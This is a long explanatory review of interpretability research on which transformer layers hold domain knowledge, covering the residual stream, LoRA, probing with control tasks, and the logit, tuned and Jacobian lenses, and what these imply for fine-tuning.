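# Where domain knowledge sits in the layers of a language model, and what that means for fine-tuning

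## What does it mean to say that knowledge sits at a certain depth?

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from the text before it. Nearly all current ones are transformers, which pass the text through a stack of layers, usually a few dozen, each with the same design but its own weights. Training sets those weights using a huge and varied body of text, so one model can answer questions about medicine, contract law or bridge design without being built for any of them. To improve the model in one field, correct a fact in it, or remove knowledge that would help someone make a weapon, people have to change some of its weights. A common view is that the middle layers work out what is specific to a field, while the last layers do the same job for every field.

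Whether that view is right depends on what "knowledge" and "sits" mean in it, and researchers use both words in several ways.

### The stack as a running sum

The model first cuts a text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each one. Every layer then adds something to that vector. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running total the residual stream. A layer adds to it twice. Its attention part brings in information from the streams of earlier tokens, and its feed-forward part, the MLP, processes each token position separately. If h_l is the stream at one token after layer l, then

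h_l = h_(l−1) + attention_l + MLP_l

where the MLP takes h_(l−1) + attention_l as its input. After the last layer a readout matrix turns the stream into one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and the highest score marks the likeliest next token.

Since the stream is a sum, whatever layer 5 adds stays in it until some later layer cancels it. Finding a piece of information after layer 20 therefore doesn't show that layer 20 added it. The sum also lets researchers attribute parts of an answer to individual components. *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (Keng and Sun, 2026) writes the logits as a sum of contributions from every MLP and every attention head (attention in each layer consists of several heads working in parallel). This sum counts only direct contributions, so if layer 5 matters because it changes what layer 20 does, the sum attributes that effect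 to layer 20.

Models have different numbers of layers, so a layer's number means little by itself. Layer 8 is a quarter of the way up Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, and two thirds of the way up the smallest GPT-2, which has 12. Relative depth, the layer's number divided by the number of layers, puts both on a scale from 0 at the input to 1 at the output. It also shows that some disagreements are largely about wording. *Beyond Memorization* (2025), a study of editing medical facts, got its best results in layers 4–8 of LLaMA models and contrasts these "shallower" layers with the middle layers of earlier work on general facts. Yet the best-known editing methods from that earlier work change layers 4–9 of the 28-layer GPT-J, according to *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023). In relative depth, the two ranges are 0.13–0.25 (for the 8B LLaMA) and 0.14–0.32.

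### Four things that go by the name of domain knowledge

Here is an exam question. A 20 kg child has a fever, and the paracetamol syrup contains 120 mg in 5 ml. How much syrup is one dose: (A) 6.25 ml, (B) 12.5 ml, (C) 25 ml or (D) 50 ml?

To answer the question properly, a model first has to recognise that it is about medicine, and dosing in particular, which is domain recognition. It has to recall a fact that the question leaves out, the usual dose of 15 mg per kilogram. It has to apply a procedure, multiplying 15 mg by 20 to get 300 mg, then dividing by the syrup's 24 mg per millilitre to get 12.5 ml. It also has to put the result in the expected form, which here is the letter B and on a ward might be "12.5 ml every four to six hours". Vocabulary and answer format are visible in the output, but a model can have them without the rest.

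In practice, a model can know what a specialist word means without reliably classing it as specialist. Keng and Sun gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct terms from hospital records and asked it to choose the right definition from five; it was right 76.1% of the time. When they asked whether the same kind of term was jargon in its context, yes or no, it was right 58.8% of the time, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Spotting jargon is a narrower ability than recognising a field. Keng and Sun also looked for components that were good at spotting jargon in both medicine and materials science but unremarkable on ordinary yes/no questions. They found nine, between layers 15 and 29 of 32 (relative depth 0.47–0.91), mostly earlier than the final layers that dominated the medical ranking before this filter. From the ranking, they conjecture that a separate, later circuit may format the answer, but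 they did not test this directly.

### Ways of teaching a model a field

Fine-tuning trains a finished model further on a narrower set of data, such as medical questions and answers. Continued pretraining keeps the original task of predicting the next token but uses raw text from the field, such as journal articles or court judgments. Full fine-tuning can change every weight in the model.

LoRA, which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) introduced in *LoRA*, is the cheap alternative. It freezes each chosen weight matrix W and trains a small addition to it, so that the model computes with

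W + BA

in place of W. If W has d rows and k columns, B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns, where the rank r is a small number. B starts at zero, so the model is unchanged when training begins, and a constant divided by r scales the product BA. The number of trained values is r(d + k). With a matrix of 4096 by 4096 and rank 8, sizes that *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) also uses as its example, that makes 8 × 8192 = 65,536 trained numbers against about 16.8 million in W, or one for every 256.

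LoRA suits questions about depth because an experimenter can attach it to a few layers and leave the rest unchanged. But the layer number doesn't identify which part of the layer was trained. Hu and colleagues attached their additions to the attention matrices and kept the MLPs frozen, while much of the research on facts points to the MLPs.

Researchers disagree about what domain training adds to a model. *What Does Neuro Mean to Cardio?* (2025) reports that fine-tuning a model on one clinical specialty raised the probability of that specialty's terms and those of other specialties by similar amounts. The paper interprets this as a sign that the training mostly moved the model towards clinical language and added few new clinical facts. If so, a map of the layers that changed would mostly show where the model handles clinical vocabulary.

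### Four senses of "located"

Suppose a four-layer model completes the sentence "The usual dose of paracetamol for a child, in mg per kg, is" with "15", and we want to know which layer holds the dose. Layer 1 combines the words into a vector that represents the question. Layer 2 converts this into v15, a vector that represents the answer. Layer 3 handles punctuation and adds nothing relevant. Layer 4 converts v15 into the token "15".

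The knowledge is *readable* after layers 2, 3 and 4. A probe, a small classifier that predicts a property from a layer's activations, would find it as easily after layer 3 as after layer 2.

The answer *depends* on layers 1, 2 and 4. Delete layer 3 and the model still completes the sentence correctly.

Suppose a hospital wants the model to give 10 instead and trains all four layers on the new figure. Training adjusts each weight according to how much a small change in it would reduce the error, and most of the *change* could happen in layer 4, which only has to map v15 to "10".

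Finally, if we freeze everything except layer 3, that layer can learn to add v10 − v15 to the stream, which replaces v15 with v10 before the stream reaches layer 4. Training layer 3 alone is *enough* to change the answer, even though layer 3 never stored the dose and wasn't needed to produce the original answer.

Three studies of Llama-3.1-8B give three different depths for something like factual knowledge. Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, took prompts such as "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is" and froze the stream at the name, so that higher layers could not change it. On average, the model still answered correctly when they froze it after layer 4.6, a relative depth of about 0.14. Keng and Sun found the strongest direct contributors to a correct definition in layers 17–31 (0.53–0.97). Ramnauth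 and Scassellati (2026), in *Localized Adaptation Reveals Distinct Learning Signatures in Transformers*, used LoRA to teach the model invented facts in one quarter of the stack at a time. It answered 52.1% of direct and reworded questions correctly after training in a late quarter and 32.4% after training in an early one. Training the whole stack raised this to 89.6%, so a late quarter alone was not enough to match it. The three results are compatible because the first concerns when the name's own tokens hold enough information for the answer, the second which parts of the model directly raise the correct answer letter's score at the output, and the third where new facts are easiest to add.

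Each sense of depth can mislead. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (Li and Subramani, 2025) studied 25 models and found that a word's dictionary form was easiest to read in the earliest layers, but its grammatical inflection was about equally easy to read in all of them, so probing doesn't place inflection at any particular depth. A probe may also pick up something other than the property being studied. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026) separates reasoning questions from factual ones almost perfectly in the first few layers, and suggests that differences in wording and format between the source datasets may explain it. Measuring dependence has the opposite problem, since a layer that normally matters can look dispensable when other layers are able to take over its role. For editing, Hase and colleagues found that the layers where tracing placed a fact barely predicted the layers where editing it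 worked.

The depth at which training works also depends on the kind of domain knowledge being taught. In Ramnauth and Scassellati's experiments, training only the early layers taught new words almost as well as training the whole stack (97.2% against 99.7%), while the middle quarter of the layers was the best single region for multi-step procedures. *Transformers Stop Thinking Too Early, and a Tiny LoRA Fixes It* (2026) reports a sharper contrast in a model that runs the text through the same layers several times. A LoRA at layer 6, active only in the last of four passes, raised the score on a step-by-step task from 2.5 to 21.6. A LoRA trained the same way at layer 20 taught the model the answer format but left the score at 2.6.

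### The middle-layer account and its rivals

The common view, called the middle-layer account here, is that domain-specific work peaks in the middle layers and that late layers do the same work for all domains. Sharma, Wolfers and Yıldız (2025) come closest to stating both claims in *Beyond Benchmarks*. They followed GPT-2 models through continued pretraining on scientific fields and concluded that initial-to-mid layers extract a subject's attributes, while later layers mainly predict the next token.

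The older general picture behind this comes from *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark, 2024), which proposed four stages for models of up to 6.9 billion parameters: the first layers join tokens into words and names, the layers up to about halfway build features, the layers after that turn features into predictions, and the last layer sharpens the result. *The Shape of Wisdom* (2026) still gives a three-stage version as background. But Lad and colleagues averaged their measurements over random passages from a mixed corpus, not sorted by field, and they warn that the stages overlap and that particular kinds of token may follow their own course. Their stages make it plausible that late layers have one general job, but do not establish that the same late components do that job for medicine and for law. The weights that make "mg" more likely after a dose may differ from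 those that make "plaintiff" more likely in a judgment. If they do, the late layers are domain-specific in a way that matters for choosing which layers to train.

A rival account is that knowledge is stored in the early layers. *Beyond Memorization* supports this account, and *Medical Interpretability and Knowledge Maps of Large Language Models* (Marinescu, Gruber and Fajardo, 2025) partly supports it. The second paper combined four methods and concluded that Llama3.3-70B processes most medical knowledge in the first half of its 80 layers. However, its ranges are wide. It placed knowledge of drugs in layers 15–45 (relative depth 0.19–0.56), which fits the middle-layer account at least as well, and its methods did not settle whether knowledge of diseases is in layers 0–5 or 27–37.

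The opposite view is that knowledge is stored in the late layers. *Who Does What in Deep Learning?* (2025) examines a model whose layers each contain several specialised sub-networks, called experts. When the model matched countries to capitals, the first and last layers mattered most and the middle ones very little. The experts that specialised by domain were in the later layers. The domains were arithmetic, language and factual knowledge, which differ more from one another than cardiology and tax law do, but the results still go against both claims of the middle-layer account.

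The remaining possibility is that knowledge is spread over the whole stack. Hochman and colleagues found that a typical fact needs several layers, often with gaps between them. For 80.1% of the facts they tested in Llama-3.1-8B, they also found a different set of layers that produced the same answer. On average, this set ended near layer 14, while the original set ended near layer 5.

The table lists the experimental results to expect under each account. Besides probes, it covers the logit lens, which applies the model's final readout to an earlier layer; reconstruction, which rebuilds activations from a learned dictionary of features; and activation patching, which swaps activations between two runs to see what the answer depends on.

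| Evidence | Middle-layer account | Early storage | Late storage | Spread over the stack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe for a domain fact | Accuracy climbs in the middle, then levels off | High from early on | Climbs near the end | Climbs gradually |
| Logit lens | Answers surface after the middle, in the same way for every field | No clear prediction: an early fact may stay invisible until late | Answers surface at the end, in ways that differ by field | Answers gain ground slowly |
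| Reconstruction with a general dictionary | Extra error on domain text peaks in the middle and then fades | Extra error peaks early | Extra error grows towards the end | Extra error at all depths |
| Patching or removing layers | Middle layers affect one field, late layers all fields equally | Early layers affect one field | Late layers affect one field and spare others | No single layer is decisive |
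| Weight change in fine-tuning | Largest in the middle | Largest early | Largest late | Roughly even |
| Training one region alone | Middle comes close to the whole stack | Early comes close | Late comes close | No region comes close |

Some of these tests separate the accounts better than others. Weight change is weak evidence because, as in the four-layer example, training may alter a layer that had no part in storing the fact. Removing early layers is also hard to interpret, because all later layers depend on them. Lad and colleagues found that deleting the first layer severely damaged predictions on ordinary text, so an experimenter who wants to show that medical knowledge is stored early must show that the removal harms medicine more than everything else. Testing the claim that late layers serve all domains alike requires at least two domains, preferably with a control task outside both.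 Keng and Sun used medicine, materials science and a set of general yes/no questions. Marinescu and colleagues mapped only medicine, so their maps cannot show whether the late layers would look the same for law.

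## At which depths can domain information be read by a probe?

If the middle-layer account is right, a probe for a medical fact should do badly on the early layers, improve through the middle ones and then level off. Researchers have probed dozens of models layer by layer, but mostly for simpler information, such as the tense of a verb or the subject of an exam question. A probe can also find information that the model never uses.

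### Training and scoring a probe

In their study of 25 models, Li and Subramani followed the usual procedure. They ran sentences through each model and saved the residual stream at one target word after every layer. For each layer they then trained separate classifiers on 70% of the words, kept 10% for choosing settings and tested on the remaining 20%. Their simplest classifier was linear. If X has one row of activations per training word, and Y has a 1 in the column of each word's correct label and 0 elsewhere, the probe's weights are

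W = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹XᵀY

where I is the identity matrix and λ, here 0.01, keeps the weights small. To label a new word, the probe multiplies its activations by W and picks the label with the highest score. The share of test words it gets right is the accuracy at that layer, and doing this for every layer gives a curve over depth.

The curve shows how easy the information is to extract, not how much of it there is. A powerful enough probe with enough training data could identify the prompt's words from the first layer and work out the answer by itself. Researchers therefore prefer simple probes, but even these can learn too much. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) gives the example of a part-of-speech probe that learns to label "walk" as a verb. The probe may have memorised the word without reading anything about its role in the sentence.

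Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. They gave each word in the vocabulary a random label, the same one every time the word appears, and trained a probe on those labels. Since the labels mean nothing, the probe can only succeed by memorising them. Then

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

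A probe that scores 95% on the real task and 60% on the control has a selectivity of 35 points. If it scored 93% on the control, its selectivity would be only 2 points and the 95% would be much less impressive. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, low selectivity means that we can't tell what the probe relied on, so it doesn't prove that the information is missing.

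Selectivity is harder to interpret when comparing layers, because control accuracy probably changes with depth. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, objected that the best possible classifier for a control task is a pure memoriser. To memorise labels for words, a probe must be able to tell the words apart, which depends on the activations. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that control accuracy dropped substantially on the activations of a random model. In Li and Subramani's linear probes, accuracy on a word's dictionary form started at 0.8–1.0 and declined with depth, most steeply in Turkish, from 0.95 to 0.25. If control accuracy declines in the same way, selectivity will rise towards the later layers even when the property is no easier to read there.

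Li and Subramani reported selectivity of 0.4–0.6 for grammatical inflection and close to zero for dictionary forms, and concluded that models memorise the latter. But a word nearly always has the same dictionary form, so the real task, like the control task, is to match words to fixed labels. Selectivity would therefore be low however the model stored its vocabulary. It is also unclear whether the dictionary form fades with depth or only becomes harder for a linear probe to read, because the study gives conflicting reports of whether small neural networks read it better or worse than linear probes do.

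### Recognising a field with no model at all

Control tasks help less with domain recognition than with word-level tasks. In word-level tasks, a probe can memorise a word's random label during training and reuse it in testing, because the same words appear in both sets. Exam questions normally don't repeat across the two sets, so control accuracy will be near chance and selectivity will just be the accuracy above chance.

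A better comparison is a bag-of-words classifier, which counts the words in a text and ignores their order. For each field, it adds up the weights assigned to those words. "Paracetamol" and "fever" are enough to classify the dosing question as medical, though the classifier contains no information about doses.

Some probes are bag-of-words classifiers in disguise. Suppose we average the input vectors of all n tokens in a text. If E is the embedding matrix, with one row per vocabulary token, and c lists how often each token occurs, the average is Eᵀc/n. (Some models also add position information, which we can ignore here.) A linear probe with weights w then computes

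w · (Eᵀc/n) = (Ew) · c/n

which is a weighted word count, with Ew as the weights. This probe can often recognise a field at depth 0, before any layer has run.

Many researchers probe only the last token, which in an exam prompt is often the colon after "Answer". At depth 0 that colon has the same vector in every prompt, so a probe can't identify the field from it until attention has copied information from earlier tokens. The field in the same model can therefore seem readable from depth 0 or only several layers later, depending on which tokens the experimenter used.

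### Telling medicine from law

In *Exploring How LLMs Capture and Represent Domain-Specific Knowledge* (2025), Hipolito Garcia, Madrigal Diaz and colleagues at Microsoft and Rice University looked for signs of a question's field in the activations of four models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. Half of the questions in their main comparison came from MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, and were sorted into maths, biomedicine, law and humanities. The other half came from separate datasets in the same four fields. At each layer, they calculated the standard deviation of the numbers in the last token's activations, which gave one curve over depth per question.

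Questions from the same field tended to have similar curves, although the curves for maths and biomedicine overlapped. In Llama 2, most fields were hard to tell apart at first glance. When the researchers varied the datasets and the wording of the prompts, the curves for Phi-3-mini differed up to layer 16 of 32 and were stable after that. They concluded that the deeper layers maintain a representation of the domain.

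A standard deviation is a crude summary, however. If the entries in a vector average about zero, their standard deviation is about the vector's length divided by the square root of the number of entries. The curves therefore mainly show how large the residual stream is at each layer. That size could depend on the length or style of the text, and court opinions differ from school maths problems in both.

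The second experiment used the full activations. A classifier assigned each question to a field, which determined the version of Phi-3-mini that answered it: one fine-tuned on maths, one fine-tuned on medicine, or the original for law and humanities. Average accuracy was 39.5%, compared with 35.2% when the version was always matched to the question's true field.

That is not good evidence of domain recognition. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the maths version answered 40.0% correctly, and the classifier's choices raised this to 56.0%. A classifier that recognised every problem as maths would have sent them all to the maths version and scored exactly 40.0%, so the improvement came from problems sent elsewhere. Hipolito Garcia and colleagues also trained DeBERTa, a smaller language model, to classify the text directly. Its choices gave an average of 35.0%, very close to what perfect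 recognition would give, so it may well have been better at recognising domains. They included no bag-of-words baseline.

They also varied how many layers they gave the classifier. It began to beat the matched versions when given layers 1–26 and did best with all 32. Since each input included every layer up to the cutoff, we can't tell from these results which layers carried the information.

In *The Representation Landscape of Few-Shot Learning and Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (NeurIPS 2024), Doimo, Serra and colleagues looked for subject information without training a probe. They took the last token's activations for 9,181 MMLU questions, used an algorithm to find dense clusters, and checked whether the clusters matched the 57 subjects. They measured the match with the adjusted Rand index, which is based on the share of question pairs that are together in both groupings or apart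 in both. The index is corrected for chance, so random clusters score about 0 and a perfect match scores 1.

With five solved examples before each question, the index for Llama 3 8B peaked at 0.82 around layers 3–4 of 32, a relative depth of about 0.1. At layer 4, in 75 of the 77 clusters, more than 80% of the points came from a single subject. The index peaked at 0.72 near layer 7 of 80 in Llama 3 70B, and at 0.63 near layer 5 of 32 in Mistral 7B. Past the middle of Llama 3 8B, the number of clusters fell from 60–70 to 10–20. In the fine-tuned version, these later clusters followed the answer letter, A to D, with an index of about 0.25. With examples but no fine-tuning, the index for answer letters stayed below 0.05 in the 8B model but reached 0.35–0.40 in the 70B model.

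This convergence fits the idea that late layers do one general job, but multiple-choice questions make it likely anyway. Every subject has the same four answer options, so the activations have to converge on them by the end. Activations for medical and legal advice in free text might not converge at all.

The early peak also depends heavily on the examples. Without them, the index never rose above 0.27. The pool had exactly five examples per subject. If each question came with examples from its own subject, as is standard practice, all the prompts in a subject shared the same five examples, and the clusters may partly reflect this repeated text.

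Information can still be readable when the index is low. With five examples, Llama 3 8B answered about 65% of the questions correctly, so its own readout could extract the right letter from the last layer even though the clusters there hardly matched the letters. A trained probe might likewise read the subject from layers well past the point where it stops shaping the clusters.

### Looking for more than the subject

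Intermediate layers often give a better general summary of a text than the last layer does. In *Layer by Layer*, Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025) used the output of each layer to represent whole texts in 32 tasks, such as classification, clustering and ranking by relevance. In nearly every task, some intermediate layer beat the last, by 2 to 16 percentage points on average, and the best layer was often about halfway through the model.

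Skean and colleagues attributed this to next-token training, which seems to make models compress their input in the middle layers. Results from image models gave some support, since the last layers were best in four models with other training objectives, while a model that predicts the next patch of an image peaked in the middle. But BERT, which fills in missing words and can see the text on both sides, also did better with intermediate layers, even though it showed little compression. Skean and colleagues also suggested that the very last layer may be too specialised in the training objective. That could explain BERT's result as well, because a vector that has to pick out one word is a poor summary of the rest of the text.

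Chang, Deng and Chen (2025), in *The Generalization Ridge*, measured something closer to the model's actual task, namely how much each layer's activations reveal about the correct next token. They took a batch of inputs and made two tables of similarities, G_Z for the activations at one layer and G_Y for the correct tokens. After scaling each table so that its diagonal sums to 1, they estimated the shared information as

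I = H(G_Z) + H(G_Y) − H(G_Z ∘ G_Y), with H(G) = −tr(G log G)

where ∘ multiplies the tables entry by entry (and rescales the result). The estimate is high when inputs with similar activations also have similar correct answers.

One of their tests used number sequences that go up by a fixed step and wrap around at a limit, like hours on a clock, with a random number attached to each item as noise. In GPT-2 Small, fine-tuned to continue these sequences, the estimate rose from 0.08 after layer 1 to 0.33 after layers 10 and 11, then fell to 0.15 after layer 12. Chang and colleagues call the peak a "generalization ridge" and place it in the intermediate layers, though most people would call layers 10 and 11 of 12 late (a relative depth of 0.83–0.92). The peak's position also changes with the task. When Llama 3.1 8B and a small Qwen model summarised news articles, the peak came in the early to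 intermediate layers, and a GPT-2 cut down to eight layers had no peak.

The answer was not lost when the estimate fell after its peak. Predictions taken directly from each layer, as in the logit lens, had an overall accuracy of 71.7% at layer 11 and 70.5% at layer 12, although the estimate had more than halved. However, the model generalised less well in the last layers. From layer 10 to layer 12, accuracy rose from 72.9% to 100% on sequences with the limit used in training and fell from 56.9% to 41.4% on sequences with other limits. In this model, at least, the last layers were the most closely fitted to the training data, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that late layers do the same work for every input.

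The study that comes closest to domain facts is Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness Is a Direction*, from October 2026. They used ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, and ran each question through the model once with every possible answer attached. They saved the activations h at the last token, scaled to length 1, and for 50 questions computed

d = average of [h(correct answer) − mean of h(wrong answers)]

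The method answers a new question by taking the dot product of d with the activations for each candidate answer and picking the candidate with the highest result. Qwen-2.5-1.5B scored 61.1% this way, compared with 41.0% when choosing by its own probabilities. An ordinary trained probe did about equally well.

Armstrong and colleagues put the best layer at 56–70% of depth in all five models they tried, which had 1 to 8 billion parameters. They only tested nominal depths from 60% to 90%, so we don't know how readable correctness is at 30% or 50%. For Llama-3.2-1B, the chosen layer was the shallowest one tested (layer 9 of 16, or 56% after rounding down). That model did better on the test questions at layer 12, with 53.2% against 44.2% at layer 9, a result the researchers treat as a quirk of layer 12. Gemma-2-2B had almost no peak, with 65.0% at a depth of 0.60 and 67.8% at 0.75. Qwen-2.5-1.5B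 had the clearest peak, with 53.0% at 0.60, 60.6% at 0.70 and 48.6% at 0.80. Armstrong and colleagues put the best layer of Qwen-2.5-7B at 22 of 32, but Li and Subramani list the model with 28 layers, which would put layer 22 at 79% of depth.

d may have little to do with any particular field. The direction from the science questions also improved accuracy on high-school biology and world history, by 13.5 to 22.4 points in Qwen-2.5-1.5B and Gemma-2-2B. It therefore looks more like a general signal that an answer fits its question than like domain knowledge. The improvement also depended on the answer format. When Armstrong and colleagues used d to choose between free-text answers to trivia questions, accuracy fell from 36.0% to 35.3%.

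### From "best read here" to "stored here"

The studies measured different parts of domain knowledge, and their peaks are spread over most of the stack.

| Study | What the method looked for | Part of domain knowledge | Relative depth where it was clearest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and Subramani | Dictionary form and inflection of words | Vocabulary and form, in general text | Start of the stack for dictionary form; no clear peak for inflection |
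| Hipolito Garcia and colleagues | Field of a question | Recognition | Stable from 0.5 in Phi-3-mini |
| Doimo and colleagues | Subject of a question; answer letter | Recognition; answer format | About 0.1 for subject; 0.63–0.94 for letter (fine-tuned Llama 3 8B) |
| Skean and colleagues | General features of a text | None directly; closest to recognition | Often about 0.5 |
| Chang and colleagues | Next number in a sequence | Procedure, outside any professional field | 0.83–0.92 in GPT-2 Small |
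| Armstrong and colleagues | Whether a given answer is correct | Recall of facts, mixed with reasoning | 0.56–0.70, with nothing shallower tested |

None of these studies tracked facts from two fields through every layer, which a direct test of the middle-layer account would require. The models they used are also small or old. Even the October 2026 study used open models from 2024.

Even if a probe read medical facts most easily in the middle layers, the facts could be stored much lower. For example, layer 4 might add the usual dose to the residual stream at the word "paracetamol", and attention in layer 15 might copy it to the last token of the question. A probe on that last token could not read the dose before layer 15, even though the weights that supplied it are in layer 4. Something like this seems to happen with facts about people, since Hochman and colleagues found that the tokens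 of a name usually hold enough information for the answer in very early layers. A decline in probe accuracy in the later layers would also be ambiguous, because those layers add information about the next token to the same vector, which may make the dose harder to read even if it is still there.

To find out whether a model uses the information a probe reads, an experimenter has to intervene on the model and check its output. Li and Subramani shifted activations in directions that stand for inflections such as the past tense, and the probes' predictions changed almost completely. But they didn't check whether the model's own text changed too. Chang and colleagues intervened by multiplying each layer's addition to the stream by an adjustable factor and training only those factors. On sequences like those in the fine-tuning data, training gave relatively high factors to the final layers of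 GPT-2 Small, where the estimate of readable information had already dropped.

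## When do domain answers appear in the model's own vocabulary?

Instead of training a probe, an experimenter can apply the model's own readout matrix after any layer to see which tokens the model would favour if it stopped there. If the middle layers work out medical answers and the late layers only put them into words, medical vocabulary should appear in these readouts well before the final layer, and perhaps the answers too.

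### The logit lens

The blogger nostalgebraist (2020), in *interpreting GPT*, introduced this method on GPT-2 and named it the logit lens. For layer l it computes

p_l = softmax(W_U · norm(h_l))

where h_l is the stream after that layer, norm is the rescaling that the model applies before its readout, and W_U is the readout matrix. Softmax turns scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the total.

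Suppose a model is completing the sentence about the usual dose of paracetamol, with a vocabulary of only three tokens: "the", "fever" and "15". Its stream has two numbers, and we leave out the rescaling. The rows of W_U are (−1, −1) for "the", (2, 0) for "fever" and (0, 2) for "15". Each token's score is the first number in the stream times the first number in the token's row, plus the second number in the stream times the second number in the row.

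| Layer | Stream | Score of "the" | Score of "fever" | Score of "15" | Probabilities, in the same order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | (−0.5, −0.5) | 1 | −1 | −1 | 79%, 11%, 11% |
| Middle | (1, 0.5) | −1.5 | 2 | 1 | 2%, 72%, 26% |
| Late | (0.5, 2) | −2.5 | 1 | 4 | 0.1%, 5%, 95% |

The early layer favours a common word, the middle layer a related medical word, and the late layer the answer.

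This reading is reliable only if the middle layer already uses the readout's format. Suppose instead that the middle layer writes the two numbers in the opposite order and a later layer swaps them back. Then (1, 0.5) stands for (0.5, 1), which gives "fever" a score of 1 and "15" a score of 2. In that case, the model would have the answer by the middle layer, but the logit lens wouldn't show it.

According to *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026), the logit lens is unreliable in early layers, is biased towards certain tokens, and fails entirely on some models, such as BLOOM and OPT.

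### Two ways to correct it

Belrose, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, added a learned correction for each layer. The tuned lens computes

p_l = softmax(W_U · norm(A_l h_l + b_l))

and training adjusts the matrix A_l and the vector b_l until the result is as close as possible to the model's final prediction. The model's own weights stay frozen. In the example above, A_l would learn to swap the two numbers. On models of up to 20 billion parameters, the tuned lens predicted the final output better than the logit lens did, and with less bias.

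However, a lens can predict the output well without showing what a layer contains. A correction trained on final outputs can learn that certain clues usually lead to a certain answer, and give that answer before the model has computed it. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, found this in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. On one prompt, the model had to identify Mars before it could answer "red". The tuned lens gave "red" from a relative depth of 0.38 onwards and never ranked "Mars" first. In roughly the first third of the layers, nearly all of the tuned lens's advantage over the logit lens came from b_l, which is the same for every input.

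Gurnee and colleagues proposed the Jacobian lens instead. It rests on a simple measurement: change one number in the stream at layer l very slightly, and record how much each number in the final layer's stream changes. A table of all these effects is a Jacobian matrix. They averaged it over 1,000 texts, and over the effects on the current token position t and all later positions t′:

J_l = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_l,t for t′ ≥ t

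p_l = softmax(W_U · norm(J_l h_l))

If J_l is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged, this is the same as the logit lens. In the example, a small change to the first number would change the second number at the end, so J_l would contain the swap.

*A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, which Anthropic requested, explains why this should work better than a trained correction. When a model processes text about basketball, later layers usually compute many associated ideas, and a correction fitted to the final layer will pick those up too. A tiny change doesn't trigger those associations, so its effect mostly reflects what is already in the stream.

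Including later positions also lets the Jacobian lens find words that the model won't say next but might say at some point. When Sonnet 4.5 was completing "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens found "spider" in the middle layers, which is in neither the prompt nor the answer. On six sets of prompts with a known intermediate step like this, the Jacobian lens found the step more often than either of the other lenses. It was the worst of the three at predicting the next token, which it isn't designed to do.

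In Sonnet 4.5, the readouts were mostly noise in the first third of the layers. They showed recognisable concepts from a relative depth of about 0.38 to 0.92, and the next token after that. The early noise could mean that those layers hold nothing the model could put into words, or that the lens can't read them. Gurnee and colleagues leave this open, but one of their tests suggests that something changes at 0.38. They blended the input vectors of two countries' names and measured, without a lens, how close the stream was to each country at every layer. The closeness followed the proportions of the blend in early layers, but from about 0.38 onwards the stream was close to one country or the other.

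This pattern resembles the middle-layer account, but the prompts weren't sorted by professional field. In *J-space, open models*, a set of informal experiments run mostly by an AI agent, Elie found similar early, middle and late blocks in Qwen3-1.7B. The lens also changed with the texts used for the average, so the choice of texts may matter. Gurnee and colleagues got no real improvement from restricting the texts, though they don't mention trying texts from a single field such as medicine.

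### Related words in GPT-2 XL

Sharma and colleagues used the logit lens to measure how many of a layer's top tokens relate to the subject, which is a looser test than whether the answer has appeared. They took about 300 key phrases, such as "machine learning" and "policy optimization", from the abstracts of papers on artificial intelligence. For each phrase, they gathered related sentences from papers and listed the roughly 1,200 most frequent tokens, leaving out very short ones and stopwords such as "the" and "is".

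They then ran each phrase through GPT-2 XL on its own. After every layer, they applied the logit lens to the phrase's last token, removed stopwords and short tokens from the result, and kept the top 50. The attribute rate is

attribute rate = (how many of the 50 tokens are on the phrase's list) / 50 × 100%

so a layer with 40 matching tokens scores 80%. They also added up the probabilities of the matching tokens.

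Attribute rates were mostly between 70% and 90%. Fifty tokens drawn at random from GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 would score about 2.4%, so chance doesn't explain the match. But the lists contain many general words. The matching tokens for "machine learning" included "based" and "system", and those for "artificial intelligence" included "could" and "may". Sharma and colleagues didn't score the phrases against lists from another field, so we can't tell how much of the rate reflects artificial intelligence rather than academic English.

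The combined probability of the matching tokens stayed high until about layer 30 of 48, a relative depth of 0.63, and then dropped. Punctuation and words such as "is" and "and" replaced them. This shift is the main evidence for Sharma and colleagues' view that later layers mainly predict the next token.

However, the prompts make this result almost inevitable. The most likely next token after "machine learning" alone is a comma or a word like "is", and the same would be true of "contract law". A fairer test of the late layers needs prompts whose next word is technical.

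Sharma and colleagues ran such a test with about 3,000 prompts. Each was a sentence from a paper on artificial intelligence, cut off just before a specialist term, such as a sentence about how neural networks are usually trained, cut off before "backpropagation". They compared the original GPT-2 XL with a version that had gone through continued pretraining on texts about artificial intelligence. The extra training raised the probability of the missing term in the early-to-middle layers and raised it much more in the late ones, but the term's rank improved only in the late layers. Those layers may only amplify whatever reaches them, as Sharma and colleagues believe, or they may have learned something about the field themselves. The lens can't distinguish between these explanations because it decodes the sum of everything written up to that layer.

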